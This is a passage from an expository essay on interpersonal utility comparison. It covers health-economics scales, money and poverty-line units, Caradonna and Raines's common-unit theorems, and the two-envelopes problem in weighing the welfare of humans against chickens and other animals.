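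The usual reason is fairness, but health economists have disagreed about what fairness requires. In the 1980s Alan Williams and George Torrance described the convention as treating a year of healthy life as equally valuable to everyone. Torrance and David Feeny later suggested that a whole life in full health should have the same value for everyone. Suppose Ann could expect 40 more healthy years and Bob 10, and each values all their own years equally. Under the first convention, Ann's death is four times as great a loss to her as Bob's is to him. Under the second, the losses are equal, so each of Bob's years counts as much as four of Ann's.

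Many surveys ask about time instead of risk. In the time trade-off method, someone who finds ten years with a condition as good as six years in full health gives the condition a score of 0.6. People who consider a condition worse than death give it a negative score, and *Drop Dead* (2020) notes that there is no agreement on how low such scores can go.

Even without risk, the result of averaging depends on the choice of unit, as it did with Ann's and Bob's sandwiches and holidays. Jakubczyk imagines two friends, Rachel and Ross, judging the worst condition that a standard questionnaire can describe. Compared with full health, Rachel thinks the condition is twice as bad as death, and Ross thinks death is twice as bad as the condition. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, their scores for the condition are −1 and 0.5. The average is −0.25, so the condition ranks below death, although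 the friends' views are mirror images. If the unit were instead the step from the worst condition to full health, death would be 1.25 times as bad as the condition on average.

Jakubczyk proposes setting each person's largest possible loss to 1, whether that is death or the worst condition. Rachel's losses are then 1 for the condition and 0.5 for death, and Ross's are the reverse. The average loss is 0.75 for each outcome, so the condition and death tie. He tried this on the answers of 1,252 people in Poland, 63% of whom considered the worst condition worse than death. The condition's average score rose from about −0.42 to −0.25 in a simple regression. In a model that allowed for answers below −1, the lowest score the interview permitted, it rose from −0.45 to −0.11. A health service that used the new scores would spend more on prolonging lives and less on improving them.

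This is the zero-one rule applied to health, and it has that rule's main weakness. Adding a worse condition to the questionnaire can change the scores of all the others, which would stay the same on the usual scale. Still, Rachel and Ross show that the usual scale isn't neutral, since it gives more influence to people who care more about quality of life than about survival. Schneider and van Hout, in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*, also argue that it is unfair to measure everyone's preferences in units of time in full health.

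Another complaint is about setting the top of the scale at full health for everyone. If a woman has a permanent disability with a score of 0.7, saving her life for ten years yields 7 QALYs, while saving someone in full health for ten years yields 10. Franklin, in *Calibrating QALYs to respect equality of persons*, proposes to define full quality of life as the best health a particular person can achieve within the relevant budget. Her ten years would then count as 10 QALYs. But if a cure for her disability became affordable, the top of her scale would rise, and saving her life without curing her would count for less than before.

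*Drop Dead* questions the use of death as the bottom of the scale. According to a summary by the Office of Health Economics, the paper proposes, among other things, that theories of measurement and utility don't require death as an anchor, and that we can calculate gains in QALYs without knowing which conditions are worse than death. This is right about the zero, because moving it doesn't change the differences between outcomes. But we would still need some other pair of outcomes to fix the unit, and we would still have to place death somewhere on the scale before we could compare saving a life with relieving back pain.

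### Money as the unit

Money seems a more convenient unit, since people already use it to buy nearly everything else. *Willingness to Pay* (Donaldson, 2011) defines the value of something to a person as the most she would sacrifice to get it. We can then add up these amounts for everyone who would benefit and subtract what others would sacrifice to prevent it.

Suppose sixty people like Ann, each with $20,000, want a playground on a vacant lot, and Bob, who has $2 million, wants a car park there. Everyone's VNM utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and everyone would give up 1% of their wealth to get their way. Measured in money, the car park wins, because Bob would pay $20,000 and the sixty people would pay $200 each, or $12,000 in all. If everyone's logarithmic utilities had the same unit, each person's preference would be equally strong and the playground would win by sixty to one.

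An extra dollar usually matters less to rich people than to poor people, so a wealthy minority can buy the policy it wants. Pivato makes this objection to several methods, including one in which people bid for public policies and another known as the Kaldor–Hicks test. Under that test, a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay.

However, this objection compares the value of a dollar to a rich person with its value to a poor person, which Robbins said economists couldn't do. Pivato adds the condition that other things are equal, meaning roughly that rich and poor people would value money alike if they had the same amount. That is plausible for large groups, even if it is false for some individuals, such as a miser and a monk. Someone who rejects all such comparisons can still object to letting people buy policies, but not on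 the ground that the rich want them less.

Money isn't a fixed unit of preference strength even for a single person. If Ann won $1,980,000, she would pay $20,000 for the playground instead of $200, without wanting it any more than before on her VNM scale.

### Equal slopes at the poverty line

We can avoid part of this problem by requiring only that a little extra money matter equally to everyone at one particular level of consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, choose the poverty line, z. They start with each person's VNM utility for consumption, uᵢ(x), and replace it with

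(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(z)) / uᵢ′(z),

where uᵢ′(z) is the slope of the person's utility function at the poverty line. On the new scale, everyone's utility at the poverty line is 0 and its slope there is 1.

For example, let the poverty line be 100. Ann is risk-averse and has VNM utility √x, while Bob values every gamble at its expected payout and has VNM utility x. Their new utilities are 20√x − 200 and x − 100.

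| Consumption | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Slope for Ann | Slope for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −100 | −75 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 200 | 300 | 0.5 | 1 |

A planner who adds up these utilities gives Ann priority over Bob when she is poor, and gives Bob priority when she isn't. Ann's utility is never higher than Bob's at the same consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber think this is right because they see risk aversion as a burden.

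They contrast their rule with a proposal by Matthew Adler, who would set the worst outcome to 0 and the poverty line to 1. Ann's utility would then be √x/10 and Bob's x/100. Suppose Ann consumes 81, and so is poor. One more unit is worth about 0.0056 to her but 0.01 to Bob, however rich he is, so the planner would take money from Ann and give it to Bob.

Fleurbaey and Zuber give two arguments for their rule. The first assumes that nobody seeks risk and that the planner meets Harsanyi's conditions, so that she maximises a weighted sum of VNM utilities. They add one axiom about transfers. Moving money from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse, as long as neither person crosses the line. If Ann is just below the line and Bob just above it, this requires

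w_A · u_A′(z) ≥ w_B · u_B′(z),

where w_A and w_B are their weights. If Bob is below and Ann above, it requires the reverse. The two sides must therefore be equal, so each person's weight is proportional to 1/uᵢ′(z).

We might want to approve of every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, not just those across the poverty line. By the same reasoning, the two sides would then have to be equal at every level of consumption, which is possible only if Ann and Bob have the same attitude to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that this stronger axiom conflicts with respecting unanimous preferences between gambles.

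Their second argument allows some people to seek risk, and compares societies with different members. It uses two new axioms. Under the first, there is a critical level of consumption. If everyone has exactly that much, adding another person who also has it makes things neither better nor worse. This sets everyone's utility at the critical level to the same number. Under the second, when everyone shares a risk equally, replacing a less risk-averse person with a more risk-averse one never makes society better off. If two people's utility curves had different slopes at the critical level, the more risk-averse person would be better off on one side of it, and some small shared risk on that side would violate the second axiom. The slopes must therefore be equal too.

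The rule limits inequality. The best division leaves nobody above the poverty line when average consumption is below it, and nobody below the line when the average is above it. Under either version of the zero-one rule, by contrast, one person gets almost everything for some combinations of preferences.

But the rule can also be harsh to sick people. Some evidence suggests that illness makes people more averse to risk. If so, the rule gives sick people above the poverty line incomplete insurance against medical costs, because an extra dollar above that line counts for less when it goes to them. Fleurbaey and Zuber concede that this may seem a double penalty, and they don't claim that their rule is the only reasonable one.

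The weights also depend on where we set the poverty line. Moving it from 100 to 400 would double Ann's weight relative to Bob's. The equal slopes come from a judgement about who should have priority, not from evidence about how much people want money. So at the poverty line, an extra dollar counts the same for a hermit who would give it away as for a father saving for his child's operation.

### Agreeing on an exchange rate

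If a fair exchange rate is always somebody's judgement, people could agree on one. The cognitive scientist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggest this in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020), which Browning and Veit review in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?* (2021). Narens and Skyrms want to measure pleasure and pain, so strength here means how intensely someone feels them.

They adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's method by replacing probability with time. An hour spent one third at intensity A and two thirds at intensity B corresponds to a gamble with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. Zero is the intensity at which an episode is neither better nor worse than no episode. Each person's scale therefore has a meaningful zero, which separates pleasure from pain, but its unit is still arbitrary.

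Narens and Skyrms think that people have always set the ratios between their units by convention, usually while believing that they were discovering a fact. They want people to set the ratios openly, by discussion. Ann and Bob might agree, for example, that one of her units counts as two of his. A researcher could then measure how many units each of them gets from a meal or a concert, convert the units to a common scale, and add them up. Several agreements may be possible, and Narens and Skyrms hold that "none is truer than another", so they give the comparison a moral status instead of a factual one.

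The rate people agree on depends on whether they treat each other with goodwill or exploit each other. If Bob relies on Ann for his job, he may accept a rate that undervalues his pleasures. He could complain that the rate is unfair, but not that it misrepresents his feelings. Like the rates Shapley derived from bargaining, it may reflect the two people's positions more than their feelings.

Narens and Skyrms also suggest multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them, which removes the need for a convention. As with the Nash rule, the ranking then doesn't depend on the unit used for each person's utility. Browning and Veit list several limits that Narens and Skyrms acknowledge in their book.

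- Pleasures and pains don't combine. The product of two people's pains is positive, for instance, so we have to calculate products for pleasure and pain separately, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against the other.
- We can't compare groups with different members, since adding a person changes the units of the product.
- With chancy options, it matters whether we average before or after multiplying. Suppose a coin toss gives Ann 4 and Bob 1, or the reverse. The product is 4 either way, so a sure 2.1 for each, with a product of 4.41, looks better. But each of them expects 2.5 from the toss and would prefer it.

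Browning and Veit mainly criticize the claim that there is no fact about whose pleasure is greater. People's brains and evolutionary history are much alike, and these similarities could make it true that one person's pain is worse than another's, even if nobody can yet measure by how much. If so, we may one day add up pleasures without a convention. Like Harsanyi's similarity postulate, this argument is more convincing for pain than for preferences about forests and cathedrals.

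### A shared unit without a shared feeling

Caradonna and Raines look for the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa thought was missing. They find it in changes to the world that we can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences. A virtual commodity is a family of transfers, φ_t, one for each amount t, that turn an outcome x into another outcome φ_t(x). Adding nothing leaves x as it was, and adding t and then s is the same as adding t + s all at once:

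φ₀(x) = x and φ_s(φ_t(x)) = φ_(t+s)(x).

Some amounts may not be feasible, as when someone has too little of a good to give up. A virtual commodity is a unit for a utility function u if, for every outcome x and every feasible t,

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t.

A group's utilities are interpersonally comparable, by Caradonna and Raines's definition, if a single virtual commodity passes this test for everyone.

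Money gives people's utilities a common unit if each person's utility is the amount of money they have plus some function of everything else, because t more dollars then add t to everyone's utility. A virtual commodity can also be a change to all goods at once, where adding t units means multiplying the quantity of every good by e^t. Suppose Ann's utility for two goods is 0.5 · ln x₁ + 0.5 · ln x₂ and Bob's is 0.9 · ln x₁ + 0.1 · ln x₂. The multiplication adds t to both utilities, so they share a unit even though Ann and Bob have different tastes.

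Caradonna and Raines begin with people's rankings of outcomes and don't assume that anyone has VNM utilities. They do assume that outcomes vary continuously in at least two dimensions and that utility functions are smooth. Their first theorem concerns one person. Write x ≿ y if she finds x at least as good as y. A virtual commodity can serve as a unit for her preferences if it meets two conditions:

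1. Invariance. Adding the same amount to two outcomes never changes which she prefers, so x ≿ y if and only if φ_t(x) ≿ φ_t(y).
2. Monotonicity. She always prefers more of it, so φ_t(x) is better than x whenever t is positive.

By Theorem 1, every virtual commodity that meets these conditions is the unit of some utility function for her, and every utility function for her has such a unit. Two utility functions for the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by a constant, so choosing the commodity fixes everything about her utility function except its zero.

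Theorem 2 is about adding up. If everyone's utilities share a unit, a planner who meets versions of Arrow's conditions, treats people symmetrically and uses only comparisons of gains and losses must rank outcomes by the sum:

x ≿ y if and only if u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x) ≥ u₁(y) + … + uₙ(y).

Sen and others had already shown that comparable units of utility lead to summing utilities across agents, but they assumed the units were comparable. Caradonna and Raines define what makes units comparable and show that the result still holds when we consider only groups that pass their test.

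Theorem 3 gives a way to check whether a group passes. The gradient ∇u(x) lists how fast a person's utility rises as each feature of the outcome changes. As long as the number of independent gradients is the same at every outcome, the group's utilities share a unit if and only if there is no outcome x with numbers c₁, …, cₙ such that

c₁∇u₁(x) + … + cₙ∇uₙ(x) = 0 and c₁ + … + cₙ = 1.

Such numbers rule out a shared unit. Adding a little of the commodity moves the outcome in some direction F, and everyone's utility must rise at a rate of 1 in that direction, so F · ∇uᵢ(x) = 1 for each person. If we multiply each equation by cᵢ and add them up, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, which is impossible. If no outcome has such numbers, we can find a suitable F at each outcome and join these directions together smoothly.

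For example, suppose Ann wants a new park to be as far north as possible, Bob wants it as far south as possible, and neither cares how far east or west it is. Their gradients are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Half of one plus half of the other is zero, so they have no common unit, and rescaling their utilities wouldn't help.

### Old rules as different choices of unit

When outcomes are gambles, several of the rules we have met turn out to be sums in different common units. The simplest unit is a translation,

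φ_t(p) = p + tγ,

where p lists the probabilities of the outcomes and γ moves probability from some outcomes to others in a way that everyone likes. If moving a full unit of probability would raise person i's VNM utility by kᵢ, we divide her utility by kᵢ so that it rises by t. The planner then maximises

u₁/k₁ + … + uₙ/kₙ,

which is Harsanyi's weighted sum. His theorem left the weights open, and Caradonna and Raines trace this to the many possible choices of γ.

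The scales from earlier in the section fit the same pattern. If γ moves probability from death to full health, we get the health economists' scale, and if it moves probability from the poverty line to slightly above it, we get very nearly Fleurbaey and Zuber's slopes. Ann's and Bob's sandwiches and holidays give two more such units, and both pass the test even though Ann's preference is stronger in one unit and Bob's is stronger in the other.

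If everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, as when the prizes are sums of money, γ can move probability from the worst prize to the best. Each person's utility then has the same range, and the planner follows relative utilitarianism.

The Nash product comes from a different kind of unit, which contracts gambles toward the worst prize:

φ_t(p) = e^t · p + (1 − e^t) · w,

where w is the worst prize for certain. A negative t mixes the gamble with more of the worst prize, and a positive t removes some of it. Either way, the amount by which a person's VNM utility exceeds that of the worst prize is multiplied by e^t, so the logarithm of this amount rises by t. Adding up the logarithms ranks gambles in the same order as multiplying the amounts themselves.

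The choice of outcomes or good used to scale agents' utilities can change the decision. Suppose Ann and Bob will each receive the same prize of $0, $50 or $100. Ann's VNM utilities for these prizes are 0, 0.8 and 1, and Bob's are 0, 0.4 and 1. They can take $50 each for sure, or a gamble with a 58% chance that both get $100 and a 42% chance that both get nothing. Ann prefers the sure $50 and Bob prefers the gamble.

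| Common unit | Ann's loss from the gamble | Bob's gain | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from $0 to $50 | 0.275 | 0.45 | Gamble |
| Moving probability from $0 to $100 | 0.22 | 0.18 | $50 for sure |
| Contraction toward $0 | 0.32 | 0.37 | Gamble |

Caradonna and Raines also show that, in a group with varied enough preferences over gambles, every common unit is a translation, a contraction or a combination of the two. For example, such a group would have no common unit if it used the squares of its members' VNM utilities. They see this as a reply to Weymark and others who call adding up VNM utilities arbitrary.

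The reply is partial because it rules out most of the alternatives, but not logarithms. On a person's VNM scale, a step from 0.1 to 0.2 equals a step from 0.8 to 0.9, while on the logarithmic scale the first step is about six times as large as the second. Sen and Weymark wanted to know which steps are equal in welfare, and having a common unit doesn't settle that.

### Two taxes and three households

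Caradonna and Raines use an example about taxes to compare their approach with adding up money. Three households buy two goods, each at a price of 1, and have utilities of the form

(√(θx₁) + √((1 − θ)x₂))²,

where θ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At these prices, θ is also the share of income that a household spends on the first good. Reform A raises the price of the first good and reform B the price of the second, by amounts that bring in the same revenue to a first approximation.

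The common unit in the example multiplies a household's whole bundle of goods by e^t. The money measure is the income a household would need at prices of 2 and 1 to be as well off as it is now.

| Household | Income | Spent on first good | Common unit, A | Common unit, B | Money, A | Money, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | −0.09 | −0.47 | −0.10 | −0.52 |
| Second | 1 | 50% | −0.22 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.39 |
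| Third | 2 | 80% | −0.35 | −0.12 | −1.16 | −0.39 |
| Total | | | −15/23 ≈ −0.65 | −15/17 ≈ −0.88 | −1.55 | −1.31 |

Reform A does less harm in the common unit, but reform B does less harm in the money measure. Most of the difference comes from the third household, which loses the most from A because it is the richest and buys mostly the first good. The common unit measures losses relative to income, so a dollar lost by this household counts half as much as a dollar lost by any other. In the money measure, the third household's dollars have the most weight, about 1.67 compared with 1.11 for the first household's, because the first good is expensive at the reference prices.

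The three money measures also fail the gradient test. When a household has one unit of each good, six times the first gradient minus nine times the second plus four times the third equals zero, but the coefficients sum to 6 − 9 + 4 = 1. Caradonna and Raines conclude that the sum of the money measures is incoherent because the measures have no common underlying unit.

But this doesn't show that B is the wrong reform, because the households have other common units. If we take the square root of each household's utility and divide it by √(1 − θ), we get

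√x₂ + √(θ/(1 − θ)) · √x₁,

which ranks bundles in the same order as before. A transfer that adds t to √x₂ raises this by t for all three households, so it passes the test as well. In this unit the total is about −0.75 under A and −0.66 under B, and B does less harm. The example tells against adding up these money measures, but a planner who rejects them could still choose either reform.

Caradonna and Raines accept that a group may have several common units and that a planner then needs economic or ethical reasons to choose one. But a group has no common unit if at some outcome no change would please everyone, as with the park, and it may have none even when everyone could gain from the same change. In one of their examples, three people each care about a different good, and a fourth has utility f(x₁ + x₂) + x₃, where f rises ever more slowly. The four have a common unit only if f belongs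 to a particular family of functions from the theory of risk.

Caradonna and Raines also don't claim to measure what people feel. Suppose Ann had a twin with exactly the same preferences who felt everything a thousand times as intensely, as Jevons thought possible. By Theorem 1, the twins' utilities share a unit only if they differ by a constant, so in any common unit both twins gain the same amount from the same change. A planner who thought the feelings of Ann's twin should count for more would have to multiply that twin's utilities by a thousand, and the twins' utilities would then no longer share a unit.

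## Averaging when the exchange rate between agents is uncertain

Someone who doesn't know the exchange rate between two agents' utilities can list the possible rates, give each one a probability and take the average. Averaging works well for most unknown quantities, but the average exchange rate depends on the choice of unit, as did the average of Rachel's and Ross's scores. Most of the literature on this problem compares humans with other animals, so in this section strength of preference means how much is at stake for an agent's welfare. In the last part, it means the trade-offs a person accepts in gambles.

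### A chicken and a human

Ann wants to divide her donations between people and chickens. She thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the equality hypothesis, a chicken counts as much as a human, and under the millionth hypothesis, it counts a millionth as much.

| Ann's unit | Other's value if equal | Other's value if a millionth | Average | A human is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 | about 2 chickens |
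| Chicken = 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | about 500,000 chickens |

Suppose a donation can help either one human or 1,000 chickens. If Ann sets the human's value at 1, the chickens together are worth about 500 humans. If she instead sets one chicken's value at 1, the human is worth about 500 times as much as all the chickens together.

Write r for the chicken's value divided by the human's. With the human as the unit, Ann averages r, and with the chicken as the unit, she averages 1/r. The two methods would agree only if these averages multiplied to 1. For two equally likely rates,

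(r₁ + r₂)/2 · (1/r₁ + 1/r₂)/2 = 1 + (r₁ − r₂)² / (4r₁r₂),

which is greater than 1 whenever the rates differ. In Ann's case it is about 250,000. St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, points out that this follows from Jensen's inequality, so it holds for any uncertain positive rate. Whichever species supplies the unit, the other comes out worth more than it would have otherwise.

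Ann's list of rates leaves something out. Let h₁ and h₂ be the human's value under the two hypotheses, on some scale that covers both. The chicken's values are then r₁h₁ and r₂h₂, and

average for the chicken / average for the human = (r₁h₁ + r₂h₂) / (h₁ + h₂).

The answer depends on how h₁ compares with h₂, which the rates don't tell us.

| Human's value if equal, if a millionth | Chicken's value if equal, if a millionth | A human is worth |
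|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 0.000001 | about 2 chickens |
| 1, 1,000 | 1, 0.001 | 1,000 chickens |
| 1, 1,000,000 | 1, 1 | about 500,000 chickens |

All three rows fit Ann's two hypotheses. If she sets the human at 1 throughout, she assumes she knows what a human is worth and is unsure only about the chicken. She assumes the reverse if she sets the chicken at 1.

Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, illustrates the missing information with two charities. A donor thinks one does five times as much good per dollar as the other, until an oracle tells her the ratio is ten to one. She could raise her estimate of the better charity, lower her estimate of the other, or do both, and she can't tell from the ratio alone which is right.

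### Two envelopes and two elephants

The problem takes its name from an older puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. If yours contains x, the other is equally likely to contain x/2 or 2x. Its average is 1.25x, so it seems you should switch. But the same argument would then apply to switching back.

If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you gain $10 by switching from the smaller sum and lose $10 by switching from the larger, so on average you gain nothing. The mistake was to treat x, the amount in your envelope, as fixed, when it is $10 if switching doubles your money and $20 if switching halves it.

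Brian Tomasik described the moral version in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on his website Reducing Suffering. In his example, one button spares two elephants some pain, and another spares one human. He assumes for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. If all animals count equally, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human, and if they count in proportion to their neurons, it is half as good. If the two views are equally likely, averaging the ratios makes helping the elephants 1.25 times as good as helping the human, but it also makes helping the human 1.25 times as good as helping the elephants.

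Counting in dollars solves the envelope puzzle, because a dollar is worth the same whichever envelope you hold. Tomasik thinks we can solve the moral version too if the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose we care only about how fast neurons fire in certain pleasure centres, and we have measured this in humans but not in elephants. If we set the human's value at 1, the two elephants' combined value is either 0.5 or 2. The average of 1.25 is correct, so we should help the elephants. Averaging in elephant units would be a mistake, because the size of that unit depends on the firing rate we haven't measured.

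But if the two hypotheses are different views about what matters, Tomasik sees no counterpart to the dollar. We can multiply all the values in the neuron-counting view by 1,000 without changing how it ranks the options. The averages are then 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, so averaging favors the human.

### Using one's own experience as the unit

St. Jules argues that our uncertainty about chickens is mostly factual. People know pain from their own experience and care about it directly. If scientists found that the human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, nobody's headache would matter less. Someone who values water and learns that ice is water still values the liquid as much as before, but she now knows that the world contains more water than she thought. Similarly, theories of consciousness are attempts to explain the experiences we already have, and they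 differ on how much of the same thing goes on in a chicken. Ann should therefore keep the human at 1.

The chicken is also a poor unit because chickens might not matter at all. St. Jules uses an example from Holden Karnofsky's writing on dividing grants between causes. If chickens count either 1% as much as humans or not at all, with equal probability, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average. Helping 300,000 chickens is then better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens is not. In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so the average is infinite however unlikely the second possibility is.

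The main objection is that other species could reason the same way. In a comment on Shiller's post, a reader called titotal imagines a human and an alien who meet in space. Each has a companion adrift, and they can save only one. Both believe that a being's worth is proportional to its number of neurons. Each thinks the other species has a tenth as many neurons as their own with probability 1/4, the same number with probability 1/2, and ten times as many with probability 1/4. The average is

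0.25 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · 10 = 3.025,

so the human should save the alien's companion and the alien should save the human's. Since their situations are symmetrical, titotal concludes that the reasoning must be wrong.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argues that this leads to a predictable loss. Someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain has no reason to favour either species, so she would agree to help a human instead of an alien if paid a penny. Once she has felt something and made that feeling her unit of measurement, she will pay two pennies to switch back to helping the alien, for a net loss of one penny.

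Shiller replies that the odds must depend on what she feels. Suppose one species' experiences are twice as intense as the other's, and the only possible intensities are N/2 and N. If she finds that her own have intensity N, the alien's must have intensity N/2. Likewise, if you open your envelope and find $100, the chances that the other holds $50 or $200 depend on which sums you thought likely beforehand, and if the sum you find is large enough, you should keep it.

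This shows how to avoid the loss, but it requires a scale of intensity that doesn't depend on anyone's own experience. St. Jules doubts that we have one. He accepts that humans and aliens might each favour the other, and suggests that they could trade. Shiller likewise thinks they may reasonably disagree, because each has evidence that the other lacks. That is plausible for beings who know only their own pain, but titotal's neuron counts are ordinary physical quantities. Before the human counts anyone's neurons, she has no reason to expect more in an alien brain than in her own. Once she learns her own count, the odds she gives to the alien having ten times as many, or a tenth as many, should depend on what that count is.

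St. Jules also admits that human experiences don't provide a single unit. If someone thinks a certain human pain is equally likely to matter half or twice as much as the frustration of a certain considered human wish, then each is worth 1.25 of the other on average. He would do the calculation separately for each possible unit, then decide between the results with a method that doesn't need a common scale.

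The results may still share a lower bound. Suppose that, for any level of importance, the probability that a chicken's interests reach a hundredth of that level is at least half the probability that a human's interests reach the full level. The chicken's average value is then at least 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005 of the human's, whichever human experience is the unit. Ann's hypotheses meet a similar condition if the human's value is the same under both, but not if it is a million times greater under the millionth hypothesis.

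### How published welfare ranges choose their unit

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has published the best-known estimates of this kind. It defines an individual's welfare range as the difference between the best and worst welfare states the individual can be in at a given time. It reviewed evidence on more than a hundred traits that might indicate how intensely an animal feels pleasure and pain, combined several models by simulation, and adjusted for the chance that the animal feels nothing. *Welfare Range Estimates* gives the results on a scale where the human range is 1.

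| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The chicken's median compares the intensity of experiences at a time, so it doesn't imply that one person is worth three chickens. Comparing whole lives would also require their lengths. To compare policies, Rethink Priorities converts changes in animals' welfare into years of healthy human life. Suppose a chicken's range is 10% of a human's, and both ranges extend equally far above and below zero. Suppose also that a hen in a cage is half as badly off as she could be, and a hen in a barn is a quarter as badly off as she could be. Moving a hen from the cage to the barn is then worth 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.025 healthy human years for each year she lives there.

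The choice of unit matters a great deal for estimates this uncertain. As a rough illustration, if we set the human's range at 1 and treat the chicken's three published values as equally likely, the chicken's range averages about 0.4. If we instead set the chicken's range at 1, the human's is 500, 3 or 1.15, which average 168, making the chicken's range about 0.006 of a human's. For salmon and shrimp, some of the possible values are 0, so the human's average would be infinite in their units.

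Shiller defends the human unit with St. Jules's argument that how bad a pricked finger feels does not depend on which way of inferring pain from brains and behaviour is right. He adds that the project assumes hedonism, the view that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and that its only uncertainty is about which traits are evidence of them. This uncertainty is therefore factual, as in Tomasik's example of the pleasure centres.

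Tomasik and Carl Shulman question whether the uncertainty about the exchange rate is entirely factual. As Shiller reports their view, "suffering" is partly an evaluative term, so even if we knew everything about a shrimp's nervous system, we might still have to decide whether its states count as suffering. If they are right, using the human unit doesn't remove the problem for shrimp. The human unit is easier to defend for chickens, whose brains and behaviour are more like ours.

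Choosing a unit also does not improve the evidence. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt at such comparisons, but thinks many people have too much confidence in its numbers. Rethink Priorities itself calls them placeholders, and argues in *Theories of welfare and welfare range estimates* that replacing hedonism with another theory of welfare would probably change the estimated differences between species by less than a factor of ten.

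### Rescaling the hypotheses or changing the average

Ann could give the two hypotheses the same range or variance instead of choosing a species as the unit. To test this, suppose she is deciding which members of a group to help, and every combination of members is equally likely to be an option.

| Group | A human's worth under equal ranges | Under equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 human and 1 chicken | 3 chickens | 2.4 chickens |
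| 1 human and 1,000 chickens | 1,000 chickens | 33 chickens |

A larger flock raises the stakes under the equality hypothesis, so these methods scale down each individual's value to keep that hypothesis from gaining influence. As a result, each chicken is worth less as the flock grows. This might be a fair way to share influence between two views, but the number of other chickens is not evidence of how much one chicken matters.

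Setting the ranges equal produces a tie in the elephants case. Tomasik rejects this method for moral uncertainty in general because it would probably favour selfishness. Someone unsure whether only her own welfare matters or the welfare of every animal on Earth matters can move much further along the first scale than the second. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend setting the variances equal, but only for theories that have no other basis for comparison.

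A geometric mean removes the conflict between units more directly. For two equally likely rates, it is the square root of their product. Ann gets √(1 · 0.000001) = 0.001 in human units and √(1 · 1,000,000) = 1,000 in chicken units, so a human is worth 1,000 chickens either way. This is the middle row of the earlier table, in which the human's value rises by a factor of 1,000 from one hypothesis to the other and the chicken's falls by the same factor. Using the geometric mean therefore amounts to assuming that both values change in this way, and nothing in Ann's evidence supports that assumption over the others.

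Using the geometric mean can also lead to a choice that is wrong under both hypotheses. Suppose it is equally likely that a chicken is worth 1 human and a fish 0.01, or the reverse. Both geometric means are 0.1, which add up to 0.2 of a human for a chicken and a fish together. But the pair is worth 1.01 under either hypothesis. So Ann would help one human instead of the pair, even though she is certain that helping the pair is better. And if there is any chance that a chicken is worth nothing, the geometric mean of its value is 0.

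St. Jules observes in the forum discussion *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything except expectational utilitarianism?* that medians avoid the conflict too, because the reciprocal of the median is the median of the reciprocal. By the published median, a human's range is about three times a chicken's in either unit. But medians don't reflect how much is at stake in the less likely cases. The chicken's median value would be 1 if Ann became 51% confident in the equality hypothesis, and 0.000001 if she became 51% confident in the millionth hypothesis.

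### Two moral theories

When the uncertainty is about morality itself, the choice of unit can determine whether a life was good. Tomasik describes Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23 after months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's happiness outweighs his suffering ten to one, while a negative utilitarian, who gives more weight to suffering, thinks the reverse. Suppose we find the two views equally likely.

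| What the theories agree on | Traditional view | Negative view | Average value of Jim's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of his happiness | 10 − 1 | 10 − 100 | −40.5 |
| Value of his suffering | 10 − 1 | 0.1 − 1 | 4.05 |

Shiller proposes looking for something that both theories value for exactly the same reasons. If one theory values only pleasure, another values pleasure and autonomy, and they agree on why pleasure is good, we can assign a given pleasure the same value in both. This works when one theory only adds something to the other. In Jim's case, it helps only if the negative utilitarian can say whether she thinks suffering is worse or happiness is less good than the traditional view holds.

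Another proposal, from a comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, is to give a dollar the same value in every theory. The commenter points out that this goes wrong if, for example, a theory's utility is the logarithm of the money we spend on its aims. The less we spend, the more another dollar is worth on that theory, so we have to reduce the theory's weight to keep the dollar's value constant. We then spend even less on its aims, and end up spending nothing.

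Some philosophers deny that moral theories share a scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* cites James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman as holding that comparisons between theories are never possible, and John Broome as holding that they almost never are. Tomasik agrees that there is no right way to average. He imagines his mind as a parliament where one faction values a chicken at 2/3 of a human and the other at 1/10. The factions bargain and divide his resources between their favourite projects. This suits donations, since Ann can give some money to each cause. It helps less with the two buttons, because she can't split that decision and would need other choices to trade against it. As with Ann and Bob's studio time, the outcome depends on each side's fallback.

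### Being unsure of one's own utility function

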